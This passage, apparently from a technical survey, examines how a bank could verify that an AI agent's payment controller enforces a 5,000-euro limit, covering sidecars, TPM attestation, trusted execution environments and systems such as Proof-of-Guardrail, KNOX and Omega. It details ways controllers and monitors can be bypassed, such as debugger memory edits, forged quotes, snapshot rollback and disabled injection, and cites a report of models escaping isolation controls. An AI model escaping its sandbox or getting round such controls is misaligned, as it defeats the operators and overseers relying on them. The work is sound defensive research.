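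Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, so an attacker who starts without administrator access may be able to take over the host by exploiting a kernel flaw from inside the agent's container. Errico's specification and ActPlane both assume that this has not happened. That assumption has become harder to justify because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models circumvented isolation controls and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure. A hijacked agent with such abilities may become a host-level adversary. Moving the controller to another machine, as *aiAuthZ* proposes, removes the shared kernel but does not protect against a dishonest supplier who administers both machines.

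The cluster's control plane, the software that controls what runs where, can defeat a sidecar without accessing its memory. Sharif uses an admission webhook to add the sidecar to the pod. When someone requests a pod, Kubernetes sends the pod's description to the webhook, which returns it with the sidecar container added. The supplier doesn't have to change the agent. If the webhook is down, Kubernetes doesn't create the pod.

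Anyone who can change the webhook can make it insert a different controller or none. Someone with fewer permissions may also be able to do this. In Sharif's design, one annotation on a pod turns the injection off, so he recommends a separate cluster rule against its misuse in production. Another annotation sets how much the agent may do and overrides the central policy. If there are no policy settings, the sidecar starts with defaults.

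Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full Trust Alchemist* that program owners may not know that webhooks can add containers to a program's pod or alter the pod's description. A pod that starts correctly can still lose its protection later, for example when a compromised cluster component changes the traffic rules and opens a new route to the outside.

### What it costs

The tool proxy in *SchemaCaps* (2026) delays each call by only 0.47 milliseconds while it checks the arguments, applies a policy and adds a signed, hash-chained receipt. That is about seven times Microsoft's figure for its in-process library, though the machines and the checks were different.

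General-purpose proxies are slower. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) breaks down the delay from Envoy, a proxy that many companies run as a sidecar. Reading and interpreting web requests took 1.8 milliseconds, or 54% of the total. Passing data between processes took 0.5 milliseconds, or 15%, so separating the proxy from the program adds fairly little of the delay. *Meshlib* (2026) found that inspecting the content of web requests took about three times as long, and used about three times as much processor time, as checking only the connection. The bank's rule requires this slower inspection because the amount is in the content.

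Zheng and colleagues found that ActPlane with 32 rules increased running time by 1.9% on a replay of agent work and by 6.5% on compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job. Like the library's delays, these are negligible compared with a call to a language model. However, the figures exclude the vault, and Sharif's procedure can add several network requests to a single payment.

The resources needed to run the sidecar are more significant. Sharif's sidecar reserves 1% of a processor core and 32 mebibytes of memory in every pod, which comes to 10 cores and about 31 gibibytes for a thousand agents. SPIRE also needs its own servers and certificate authorities, as *AIP* (2026) notes, although Uber, Stripe and Netflix all run SPIFFE in production. A company that already has this infrastructure can add a controller fairly cheaply, while a small supplier would have to build and maintain most of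 it for a single agent.

Each new component can also stop legitimate payments. Sharif's sidecar checks a list of revoked agents and models every 30 seconds. If it cannot reach the list for five minutes, it refuses by default the two most sensitive classes of action, which include financial transactions.

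## TPM quotes: hardware evidence without isolation

Whether the controller is a library or a sidecar, the supplier or its hosting company controls the key that signs the evidence. A TPM changes this because it signs with a key that the main processor cannot read. The chip records what the machine loads and signs that record when a verifier asks for it. A supplier can add a TPM to either arrangement without moving the controller. But a TPM provides no isolation, so the kernel and the host administrator can still read and change the controller's memory.

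### How the chip records what loads

A TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value straight into a register. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the current value, as *TPM-Attest* (2026) sets out:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is again SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads a boot loader, a kernel and a controller, with measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃:

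- *v*₁ = H(0 ‖ *m*₁)
- *v*₂ = H(*v*₁ ‖ *m*₂)
- *v*₃ = H(*v*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

The final value *v*₃ fixes the whole sequence, because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If another sequence of three programs also ended in *v*₃, its last measurement would have to be *m*₃ and the value before it *v*₂. The same reasoning gives *m*₂ and *v*₁, and then *m*₁. Loading the same programs in a different order therefore produces a different final value. A malicious program that loads later cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find a measurement that hashes to it.

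Each program measures the next one before starting it. An altered kernel therefore cannot prevent its own measurement, because the boot loader records it before the kernel runs. Nothing measures the firmware that starts the chain, so the verifier must trust that firmware.

A register holds only a single hash, so the machine also keeps an event log of the individual measurements. According to *TPMSpy* (2026), a verifier checks that the signature traces back to a trusted manufacturer, that the log's entries match known components and that replaying the log through the formula gives the signed values. The log needs no separate protection, because deleting an entry changes the result of the replay.

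The TPM signs the register values, together with the verifier's nonce, using an attestation key. The signed result is called a quote. *Peacock* (2026) explains that a different key, the endorsement key, identifies the chip but cannot sign quotes, so the verifier must confirm that the attestation key belongs to that chip. If the bank skipped this step, the supplier could create a key in software and sign any register values it liked. A supplier that rents a virtual machine often gets a virtual TPM, which is software run by the cloud company, so the bank has to trust that company as well.

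### Measuring the controller and its limit

Boot measurements normally stop at the kernel, but a controller is an application that starts later. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). As *PDRIMA* (2025) describes, IMA hashes files when a program reads or runs them, adds each hash to a list and extends a TPM register with that hash. A policy determines which files IMA measures.

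Suppose IMA measures both the controller and the file that contains its 5,000-euro limit. If the supplier changes the limit to 50,000, the file's hash changes, and so does the register. If the supplier alters the controller so that it cites the old policy in its receipts, the controller's own hash changes. Either way, the bank finds a measurement that does not match its reference values, and so detects the deception that signed receipts could not reveal. If IMA measured neither file, the quote would look the same before and after the change.

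*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping an AI system's safety rules in separate configuration files so that IMA can measure them individually. It also warns that IMA works best for compiled programs and fixed files, and may miss code that a Python program loads or generates while running. This is a weakness for a controller that runs as a Python library inside the agent.

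The bank also can't expect one fixed value in the IMA register, because programs start in a slightly different order each time the machine boots. The bank has to replay the log and check every entry, so it must know every program the supplier may legitimately run.

### Tying a quote to one payment

A quote with the right measurements shows that the approved controller loaded, but not that it approved this payment. To link the quote to the payment, the controller can combine the bank's nonce with a hash of the action's outcome and put the result in the quote's qualifying data. This is a small field that the caller fills in and the TPM signs along with the registers. The bank repeats the calculation with the outcome it received. If anyone has changed the outcome, the two results differ.

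*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this method to an "action evidence package". Like Farley's receipts, the package is a signed record that can form part of a hash chain, but it covers the action's outcome as well as its authorization. In the invoice case, the bank wants proof before it pays, so the outcome to bind is the controller's decision to allow the payment.

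Sokolov tested the method on one workstation with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3. Register 3 received a digest that stood in for the measurement of an AI model, though he did not hash an actual model file. He then created an artificial action record and requested a quote whose qualifying data combined the hash of its outcome with a nonce. A simple verifier checked the signature and the qualifying data, and compared the registers with a saved good state. It gave these results:

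| What Sokolov presented | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good state and fresh nonce | Attested | The signature is valid and the registers match |
| A different digest in register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested | The signature is valid, but the registers differ |
| The first quote again, in answer to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce does not match |
| A forged outcome with the first quote | Rejected | The outcome does not match the qualifying data |

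The "contested" case corresponds to the altered controller. The record looks properly authorized, while the register shows that the machine loaded something else.

Sokolov's main caveat is that emulated hardware can demonstrate the protocol but can't provide a hardware guarantee. An emulated TPM keeps its signing key in ordinary storage or memory, where an administrator can copy it and sign false register values. His verifier would not have detected the forgery because it did not check manufacturer certificates. A bank that omitted the same check would accept quotes from any supplier running swtpm.

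He also cautions that the verifier was a minimal substitute for a real one, that the action record did not come from a working agent, and that he had not tested his result terms against a real verifier's output. He acknowledges that he tried only one way of producing each result, so "expired" covered a replayed quote but not an expired certificate.

In a later Internet-Draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), Sokolov submitted quotes from an emulated TPM to Veraison, an open-source verifier. This time he put the hash of the outcome in register 4 and used the qualifying data for the nonce alone. Veraison accepted the good state and rejected both a different outcome and a quote with one altered byte. But its reference software for TPMs did not compare the nonce in the quote with the one it had issued, so an old quote could pass as fresh,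 although Sokolov did not submit one in this run. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) is about the same fault. A bank that relies on ready-made verification software needs to test it with a replayed quote.

Even with a genuine chip and a careful verifier, a quote is only weakly linked to the decision, because it does not identify the program that requested it. An administrator could leave the approved controller running, write a false approval by hand and ask the TPM for a quote containing the approval's hash and the bank's nonce. If the administrator used only tools already on the approved list, the measurements would match and every check would pass. A TPM can restrict a key to a particular register state, but every program on the machine shares that state. Sokolov acknowledges in the draft that even a hardware TPM proves only that someone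 supplied the digest, and that the truth of the record depends on the software that wrote it.

### What a measurement misses after loading

IMA hashes files, not the memory of running programs. An administrator can start the approved controller, attach a debugger and change a value in its memory from 5,000 to 50,000. The files and their measurements stay the same, so the next quote still matches the approved controller. A new nonce does not help, because it shows only that the signature is recent.

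If the debugger is not on the approved list and IMA measures it, it appears in the log as a trace of the attack. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program may not need to load any new file.

Repeated checks help with files that load later. Keylime, an open-source system, runs an agent on each machine to collect IMA measurements and TPM quotes for a separate verifier. If a machine fails a check, the verifier sends a revocation notice so that other systems can stop trusting that machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments on this arrangement in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms and five weaknesses let attackers evade IMA's detection. For the bank, a false alarm means refusing legitimate invoices because the supplier installed a security update.

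### Checking the machine while it runs

Spina and colleagues propose a more thorough answer. Their framework is a public review draft from MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. They wrote it for programs inside TEEs, but much of the evidence it collects also exists on an ordinary machine with a TPM. The framework groups this evidence in three layers and divides the third in two:

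| Layer | What it establishes | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine hardware and approved firmware | Signed hardware report, boot measurements | Mainly at boot |
| Image | The intended software loaded | Container image hashes, IMA's boot log | At boot and when containers change |
| Runtime: kernel | Nobody has modified the kernel | Hashes of its main tables, list of loaded modules | Every 60 seconds by default |
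| Runtime: application | Programs behave as expected | New IMA entries, new processes, outgoing connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

A component called the appraiser compares the evidence with reference values. A machine that fails in any layer loses its trusted status, although unusual application behaviour may only raise an alert. Not reporting for twice the normal interval also counts as a failure. The paper recommends releasing keys to a machine only while it passes. A supplier could apply this to the payment credential, so that a controller on a failed machine could no longer pay anyone.

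These checks would catch many attacks that a boot-time quote misses, such as malicious code that replaces entries in the kernel's system call table. They would not reliably catch the change to the payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000. The new-process check might detect the debugger, but Spina and colleagues place attacks that alter only data in memory outside the framework's scope. Their example of such an attack, changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator, is much like changing a payment limit.

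The kernel checks can also miss code attached through Linux's tracing features, which can add code to a kernel function without changing the tables that the framework hashes. An implementation must either list these attachments or disclose that it does not. An attacker who changes the limit just after one check also has almost a minute to send payments and change it back.

The framework also requires trust in its own components. The software that gathers the evidence and the appraiser both run inside or next to the environment they examine, and outsiders normally receive only a signed verdict. This keeps private data on the machine and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory, but an altered or badly configured appraiser could sign a false pass. Spina and colleagues therefore want the evidence to include a hash of the appraiser's settings. They also want the platform vendor to set the reference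 values for the kernel and the monitoring software, so that a customer's administrator cannot approve a modified version.

The component that publishes the verdicts could hide a failure or republish an old pass. Numbered messages, the reporting deadline and a public log make both harder, but they don't help if the appraiser issued a false verdict.

On a host with only a TPM, the appraiser is much more exposed. Some TEE hardware can run the appraiser at a higher privilege level than the kernel it examines, but a TPM provides no such level. The supplier's administrator could measure and load the genuine appraiser, then alter its memory as easily as the controller's. Continuous checks on such a host help against a hijacked agent or an intruder who has not taken over the kernel, but they protect the bank much less against the supplier itself.

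### Permission that expires

A verifier can also limit how long it relies on any piece of evidence. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) does this for agents that start simulations on high-performance computing clusters, where one command can occupy thousands of processors. Its system, Enclawed, uses a USB security device made by Metere's own company in place of a TPM. A supervisor wraps each process of a job and sends signed heartbeats, typically once a second. A group of coordinators answers with short leases, which lasted 10 seconds in the performance tests. The supervisor pauses the process when a lease runs out and kills it if the device reports tampering.

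Metere tested the system on a single machine. Supervision had no measurable effect on the main calculation of a 16-process job, which took 12.45 seconds with supervision and 12.49 without, but supervision added about three seconds to the whole job. When he disconnected the device, the first process stopped after 293 milliseconds and the others followed.

Signing speed was a tighter limit because the device took 45 to 50 milliseconds per signature and handled one request at a time. When about 28 supervised processes tried to renew their leases at the same time, some requests timed out and eight processes paused for about a second. A supplier that wants a hardware signature for every payment could face similar delays, though their length depends on the chip.

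The heartbeats provide less evidence about software than a TPM quote does. They show that the device is present and reports no tampering, but they do not measure the supervisor or the job. In the default set-up, the supervisor runs under the same user account as the job, so that account or an administrator can stop it, and the job then continues without a lease. Coordinators can see that the lease has lapsed, and a bank using a similar scheme could then refuse payments. But any process under the same account can also request signatures from the device, so a program that replaced the supervisor could keep sending valid heartbeats.

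## The TEE level: how hardware vouches for the controller and its decisions

With a TPM, the host administrator can still access the controller's memory, and any program on the machine can have the chip sign a digest. With a TEE, the processor blocks the rest of the machine from accessing the controller's memory, and the signed evidence identifies the protected program that requested it. The supplier can still switch the controller off, but it cannot rewrite the running controller or sign approvals in the controller's name unless it can break the hardware.

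### From launch to verification

The two main forms of TEE are process enclaves, which protect part of one program, and confidential VMs, which protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, describes how the hardware measures the software at launch and signs a report, which a verifier then compares with expected values. Intel's and Arm's designs use the same sequence under different names. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* gives the details for Contrast, a product that runs containers inside confidential VMs.

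At launch, the host loads the virtual machine's starting contents into memory, and the processor hashes them to produce a measurement. Contrast includes the kernel, a small start-up file system and the kernel's command line in these contents. The command line contains a hash that covers the main file system, so a changed file there no longer matches that hash. The bank does not have to trust the host, because a different image would produce a different measurement. The bank also no longer needs a list of every program on the supplier's server, as it did with a TPM, because the measurement covers only what is inside the virtual machine.

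The platforms report this measurement differently. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce the programs that run in TEEs, Intel's SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP machines report a single value. Intel's TDX machines have five registers, and software can update four of them while the machine runs, much as it extends a TPM's registers.

The processor then protects the memory while the controller runs. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) explains that SGX combines access checks in the processor with memory encryption. AMD's first version only encrypted the memory, which stopped the host from reading it, and SEV-SNP added integrity checks against unauthorized changes. An administrator on the host can therefore no longer use a debugger to change the limit in memory. However, this protection only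 blocks software outside the boundary, so the debugger would still work if the approved image let the administrator log in to the virtual machine.

To get evidence, the controller requests a quote from inside the TEE and adds data such as a hash of its decision and the bank's nonce. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how TDX uses two SGX enclaves from Intel for this. One signs the quote with an attestation key. The other checks that the key belongs to a genuine signing enclave, and a chain of certificates leads from there to Intel. An AMD processor signs its report with a key that AMD certifies.

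The verifier checks the signature, nonce and measurements as it would for any attester, and also confirms that the quote contains the hash of the decision. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that each platform has its own evidence format, so the verifier needs separate code for each.

Checking the certificates requires material from Intel as well as the quote. According to *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025), Intel supplies certificates for individual machines, lists of revoked certificates, and information about the state of the platform's firmware. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues estimate that this material increases a TDX verification request from about 9 to 38 kilobytes.

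Trustee, an open-source verifier, runs its 11 modules for different kinds of evidence in the same process, so a flaw in one could corrupt the results for every platform. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues moved the verification code into sandboxed modules. Verifying AMD evidence then took 3.67 times as long. Verifying Intel evidence took slightly less time than before, but only because they had also switched to a faster library.

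### Whom the bank has to trust

All the platforms are meant to keep the supplier's administrator out, but they differ in how much software the bank has to trust and whose signature it relies on. The last column of this table follows *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026):

| Platform | What it protects | Software the bank must trust, besides the processor's firmware | Who certifies the evidence | Clouds offering it in early 2026 |
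|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | The code in the enclave | Intel | Azure, Google, Alibaba |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The controller and its operating system | Intel | Azure, Google |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The controller and its operating system | AMD | Azure, Google, AWS |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine | The controller, its operating system and AWS's hypervisor | AWS | AWS |
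| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The controller and its operating system | The chip's manufacturer | None |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base because the enclave needs no operating system inside it. This suits a controller that does little more than compare an amount with 5,000, and it comes closest to Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to test completely. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, recommends SGX for sensitive components but not for whole agents. SGX's protected memory is limited, and every switch into or out of the enclave takes time.

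TDX and SEV-SNP let a supplier move an existing controller into a TEE with few changes. But the bank then has to trust a complete operating system, and a flaw in it could expose the controller. Forough and colleagues note that TDX offers little separation between programs inside the same virtual machine.

The root of trust for Nitro Enclaves is the cloud provider, AWS. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the AWS hypervisor keeps the measurements and produces the signed document, and that the signature is checked against AWS's own certificate authority. A supplier cannot forge this document, so it protects against the deceptive deployer. It does not protect against AWS, because no separate chip maker confirms what the hypervisor reports. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) adds that the role of Nitro's dedicated hardware in protecting the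 enclaves is unclear.

Many banks could accept this, since AWS has little reason to help a customer cheat over an invoice limit. If the supplier were part of Amazon, though, Amazon would be vouching for itself. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off the check for revoked certificates, whereas Intel's procedure includes that check as standard.

Arm presents CCA as a way to prevent cloud providers from accessing customers' data, instead of relying on them not to. CCA is newer than the other platforms, and most of its uses for AI agents are still research prototypes. heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200* reports that Microsoft built CCA functions into its own server processor and planned to offer the processor on Azure during 2026. A bank relying on such a machine would have to trust Microsoft as both chip designer and cloud operator, which is similar to trusting AWS with Nitro.

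Forough and colleagues found no platform that was best for every purpose, and little research on protecting what agents do. Most of the work they reviewed protects a language model while it answers a single request. Of the seven systems they compare in detail, only two, AttestMCP and Omega, protect tool calls. AttestMCP adds attestation to MCP, a widely used protocol between agents and tools. Omega, which runs on SEV-SNP and Nvidia's protected graphics processors, is closer to a controller in a TEE because it checks each tool call against a policy before the call proceeds. Forough and colleagues conclude that confidential computing is a useful but partial defence, mainly against whoever operates the infrastructure.

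### Finding the right measurement

A quote gives the bank a hash, which is useful only if the bank knows which program produces it. On Nitro, the build tool prints the measurements when it creates an enclave image, as AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains. One measurement covers the whole image, and others cover the kernel and the application separately. But the supplier runs the build tool, so the bank has to trust the supplier that the printed values match the published source code.

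With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. The bank, or an auditor it trusts, can then read the source, build the controller and calculate the reference value independently. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) makes Nitro Enclave builds reproducible by identifying every dependency by its hash and using tools that always produce the same output. The usual Nitro build process is generally not reproducible.

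An attestable build saves the bank from repeating the compilation. The build runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs. *Kettle* (2026) notes that checking a signature takes less work than rebuilding a program, but the verifier has to trust the TEE that ran the build. The build environment also needs its own reference value. In *Kettle*, the verifier rebuilds that one environment from public source and adds its measurement to a list of accepted values.

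*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends the method to source code that a company wants to keep secret. The builder takes the source *S* and the build settings *K*, produces a program *B* and has the TEE sign a hash of three values:

*d* = (H(*S*), H(*K*), measurement of *B*)

The bank learns that source code with a certain hash produced a program with a certain measurement, without seeing the code or the program. The bank still needs someone who has examined that code to confirm that it contains the 5,000-euro rule.

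This work recurs with every update, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the controller changes its measurement. The bank can approve each release, or it can approve whoever signs the releases. SGX supports the second option with a signer identity, and Nitro with a register that holds the hash of the certificate that signed the image. AWS recommends using the certificate for rules that need to keep working after the image changes.

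The bank would be wrong to approve a signer if the supplier held the signing key, because the supplier could sign a controller with a limit of 50,000 euros and the signer's identity would still match. An independent software company or auditor would have to hold the key. The bank also has to withdraw its approval from releases with known flaws, or a supplier could go back to one.

As with a sidecar, the measurement has to cover the policy as well as the code, and the simplest way is to build the limit into the image. Contrast uses a more flexible method, a separate policy that specifies which container images, settings and commands the virtual machine accepts. The host puts the policy's hash in a field of the hardware report, and software inside the virtual machine checks that the policy it received matches that hash. If the host enters the hash of a different policy, the bank sees the wrong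 value, and if it enters the right hash but delivers a different policy, the virtual machine's check fails. A supplier that stored the limit as one of the policy's settings could not raise it to 50,000 without changing the hash.

A hash shows that a policy has changed, but not what the policy permits. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore wrote a module that compares the policy's fixed rules with approved templates and reports its variable settings, such as the permitted images and commands, in readable form. With a similar tool, a bank could accept any limit up to 5,000 euros without approving a new hash for each supplier.

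None of these methods covers the running total that a daily limit requires. Forough and colleagues warn that an enclave or confidential VM can be vulnerable to rollback, in which someone restores an older snapshot. A supplier could restore the morning's total after each payment, and the measurement would still be correct. The controller needs a counter that the host cannot roll back, or the bank can keep the total itself.

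### A quote for every answer

Jin and colleagues combined these elements in a working system called Proof-of-Guardrail, which is meant to expose developers who skip, alter or negligently misconfigure an advertised guardrail. Developers can keep their agents' instructions secret. The system uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, so both developers and users have to trust AWS.

The guardrail is part of an open-source wrapper program, *f*, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The enclave measures *f* at launch, and *f* then loads the private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so *f* must prevent it from running commands that bypass the guardrail. When a user sends an input *x*, *f* produces a response *r* and requests a signed document with two main contents: the measurement of *f* and a commitment

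*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code, hashes the input and the response, compares both values with the attestation document and checks AWS's signature. This works because anyone can read in the public code of *f* that it makes the commitment only after the guardrail has run, and the measurement shows that this code made the request. Only code inside the enclave can request the document, so an administrator cannot obtain a signature on a false approval, as they could with a TPM.

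In the invoice example, *x* would be the payment order and *r* the decision to allow it. The commitment contains no nonce, so a supplier could reuse an old attestation document with an identical order. Nitro documents have an optional nonce field, which the bank would have to require.

Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code and the signed document. They also changed the response after the enclave had committed to it, and the hashes did not match in any of the 100 attempts.

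They then measured the delay with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, which they tested on the ToxicChat dataset. The other was Loki, a program that checks factual claims through web searches, which they tested on FacTool-KBQA. The times are in milliseconds, with the spread after the ± sign:

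| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check (ToxicChat) | 546.7 ± 223.2 | 421.2 ± 246.7 | 29.7% |
| Response (ToxicChat) | 2,828 ± 1,663 | 2,050 ± 531 | 38.0% |
| Loki check (FacTool-KBQA) | 20,408 ± 12,115 | 15,964 ± 9,582 | 27.8% |
| Response (FacTool-KBQA) | 2,408 ± 729 | 1,930 ± 472 | 24.8% |
| Creating the signed document | 97.8 ± 4.2 | – | – |
| Verifying it | 5.1 | – | – |

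Jin and colleagues give an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows alone; all four rows average about 30%. These percentages are rough because, in every row, the difference between the two set-ups is smaller than the spread of the enclave's times. Jin and colleagues attribute the overhead to encryption and to the network proxies that an enclave needs. The signed document adds only about 4% of the time for a typical response.

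The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the enclave has to hold a Linux kernel and all the guardrail's software at once. This is a small expense for a supplier paying invoices of several thousand euros, but it may not be for someone running a free chatbot.

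The guardrails made many mistakes. On unsafe content, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, so 41% of its alarms were false and it missed 46% of the unsafe content. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 on unsafe content and 0.88 on safe content. Loki scored 0.76 on false claims and 0.67 on true ones. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and look for inputs that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

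Llama Guard did not run inside the enclave either. The wrapper called it through an outside service, so the evidence shows where *f* sent the request, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model. A fixed payment limit avoids both problems because the comparison runs inside the enclave and gives the same result every time. A supplier whose policy needs a language model could run it on a protected graphics processor. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the protection reduced throughput by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100.

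### One quote for many decisions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that requests one quote per run instead of one per action. It is designed for regulators who want to test an agent before its release, and runs on Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100. A planner turns the user's request into a manifest of expected tool calls, permitted system calls and applicable regulations. A reference monitor checks each action against the manifest and records its decision. The numbered records form a hash chain, as Farley's receipts do. The quote contains the last value in the chain and a hash of how the records are connected, so it covers every decision in the run.

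That suits a regulator who reviews a finished run, but the bank needs evidence before it pays, so KNOX's other shortcut is more useful here. When the virtual machine starts, it creates a signing key in protected memory and includes the public half in a quote. It can then sign each record with the private half. The bank would verify the quote once, then check an ordinary signature on each payment.

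This adds evidence of which program made the decision, something Farley's receipts lacked. A quote can show that the approved controller created the key, and the bank can confirm from the source code that the controller never releases it. The receipt format can stay the same.

Duddu and colleagues measured about 4 milliseconds for a quote and 0.1 for a signature. For 100 actions, the two methods compare as follows:

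| Method | With Nitro's 97.8 ms per quote | With KNOX's 4 ms per quote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 quotes | 9,780 ms | 400 ms |
| One quote and 100 signatures | 107.8 ms | 14 ms |

The Nitro column uses KNOX's signing time, so it is only an estimate. On these figures, the signing key reduces the time by a factor of about 91 on Nitro and 29 on TDX. A Nitro controller that requested its quotes one after another could approve only about ten payments a second. The time saved matters to a payment processor but would be negligible for a supplier with a few dozen invoices a day.

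If a flaw in the controller leaks the signing key, a thief can sign approvals on any machine until the bank stops accepting that key. If every action needed its own quote, the thief would have to get each approval from inside the TEE. A quote also records the current firmware version, which a later signature does not. The bank should therefore require a new key and a new quote at regular intervals and after any important security update.

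In KNOX's tests on simulated tools, the checks that compared an action with an exact rule made no mistakes. The language model that judged whether disclosures complied with privacy law was less reliable. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the three agent models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it blocked 4–10% of the permitted ones. The added work took less than 1% of the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself.

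The monitor cannot inspect system calls that a tool makes while it runs, so KNOX relies on filters in the virtual machine's kernel to stop the forbidden ones. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the violations, and the monitor and filters together prevented all of them. But Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote does not show that KNOX installed the filters. Recording the filters in one of TDX's updatable registers would fix this, but they leave that for future work.

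### What the bank can conclude about the invoice

Suppose the supplier now runs its controller in a TEE, with the 5,000-euro limit built into the image. An auditor the bank trusts has read the source, built the same image and calculated its measurement. The bank sends a nonce and receives the order for 4,800 euros, the controller's decision, and either a quote for that decision or an attested key's signature over the order, the decision and the nonce.

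If every check passes, the bank can conclude that the approved controller, with its limit at 5,000 euros, examined this order and allowed it after the bank sent the nonce. This holds even if the supplier wants to deceive the bank, because a controller altered to apply a higher limit would have the wrong measurement.

The bank can also confirm that the controller applied a rule the bank cannot re-check, such as requiring an invoice to match an order in the supplier's books. However, those books are outside the TEE, so the supplier could add a false order for the controller to find.

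The bank must still trust the auditor who approved the source and the hardware vendor, which is Intel or AMD, or AWS if the controller runs in a Nitro enclave. It also cannot tell from this evidence whether the agent has another route to the payment service.

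## Ensuring that the agent can act only through the attested controller

The bank still has to find out whether the agent can reach the payment service without going through the controller. This is a question of complete mediation, one of Anderson's three requirements. A supplier can search its own systems for other routes, but the bank needs evidence.

A list of every route open to the agent would not help the bank, because a dishonest supplier could leave one out. The bank can instead get evidence that the agent runs in an enclosure whose only exit leads to the controller. Or it can make the other routes useless, by having the payment service refuse anything that does not come from the controller. Which of these is practical depends mainly on where the agent runs:

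| Where the agent runs | What blocks other routes | What the bank has to check |
|---|---|---|
| In the same confidential VM as the controller | Barriers inside that VM | The measurement of the VM's software |
| In a confidential VM of its own | Firmware that connects the agent's VM only to the controller's | Both VMs' measurements and the permitted channels |
| On an ordinary machine | The payment service, which accepts only the controller | The controller's measurement and the key it uses |

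### Agent and controller in one confidential VM

Omega, a system that Bodea and colleagues built for agents in the cloud, puts many agents and their controller into one confidential VM. AMD's SEV-SNP can divide such a VM into privilege levels with separate memory permissions, and Omega uses three. A small monitor at level 0 sets the permissions for the other two levels. The platform software runs at level 1, together with an orchestrator that contains the policy engine. Agents and language models run at level 2, where they cannot read or change the memory of levels 0 and 1.

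An agent at level 2 has no network connection of its own. To call a tool or another agent, it has to ask the orchestrator, which checks the call against the policy before passing it on. In Omega's policy language, the supplier's limit might look like this:

`allow_payment :- endpointIs("bank") ∧ functionIs("create_payment") ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 5000)`

The usual alternative is to run each agent in its own confidential VM. Such a VM took about 18 seconds to start, and one server can run only about 500 of them. An agent inside Omega started 181 times faster than a confidential VM and used about a tenth of the memory.

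Measuring everything for each request would also be slow, because the evidence has to cover the platform, the graphics processor, the model, the agent's code and the policy. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation, which measures the parts that rarely change once and afterwards adds only what is new. It has three phases:

1. *Platform initialization.* The processor measures the monitor. The monitor then measures the firmware and the platform software as they load, and stops the boot if either differs from its reference value. The platform also checks the graphics processor's own attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to it.
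2. *Platform attestation.* The user sends a nonce and gets back a hardware-signed report on the platform. The user and the platform also agree on an encryption key for later requests. They do this only once.
3. *Agent execution.* The user sends a task, a policy and a new nonce. If the application is new, Omega fetches its code, model and built-in policy from a registry, measures them and keeps the results. When the agent finishes, Omega measures the task, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these with the stored measurements in a new report.

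In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the user's input and the answer together about 0.2. If the measurements of the platform, model and agent are stored, a repeat request takes about 0.2 seconds instead of almost 26. However, the attestation report comes with the finished answer, so it suits the customer who set the task better than a bank that has to decide on a payment during the task.

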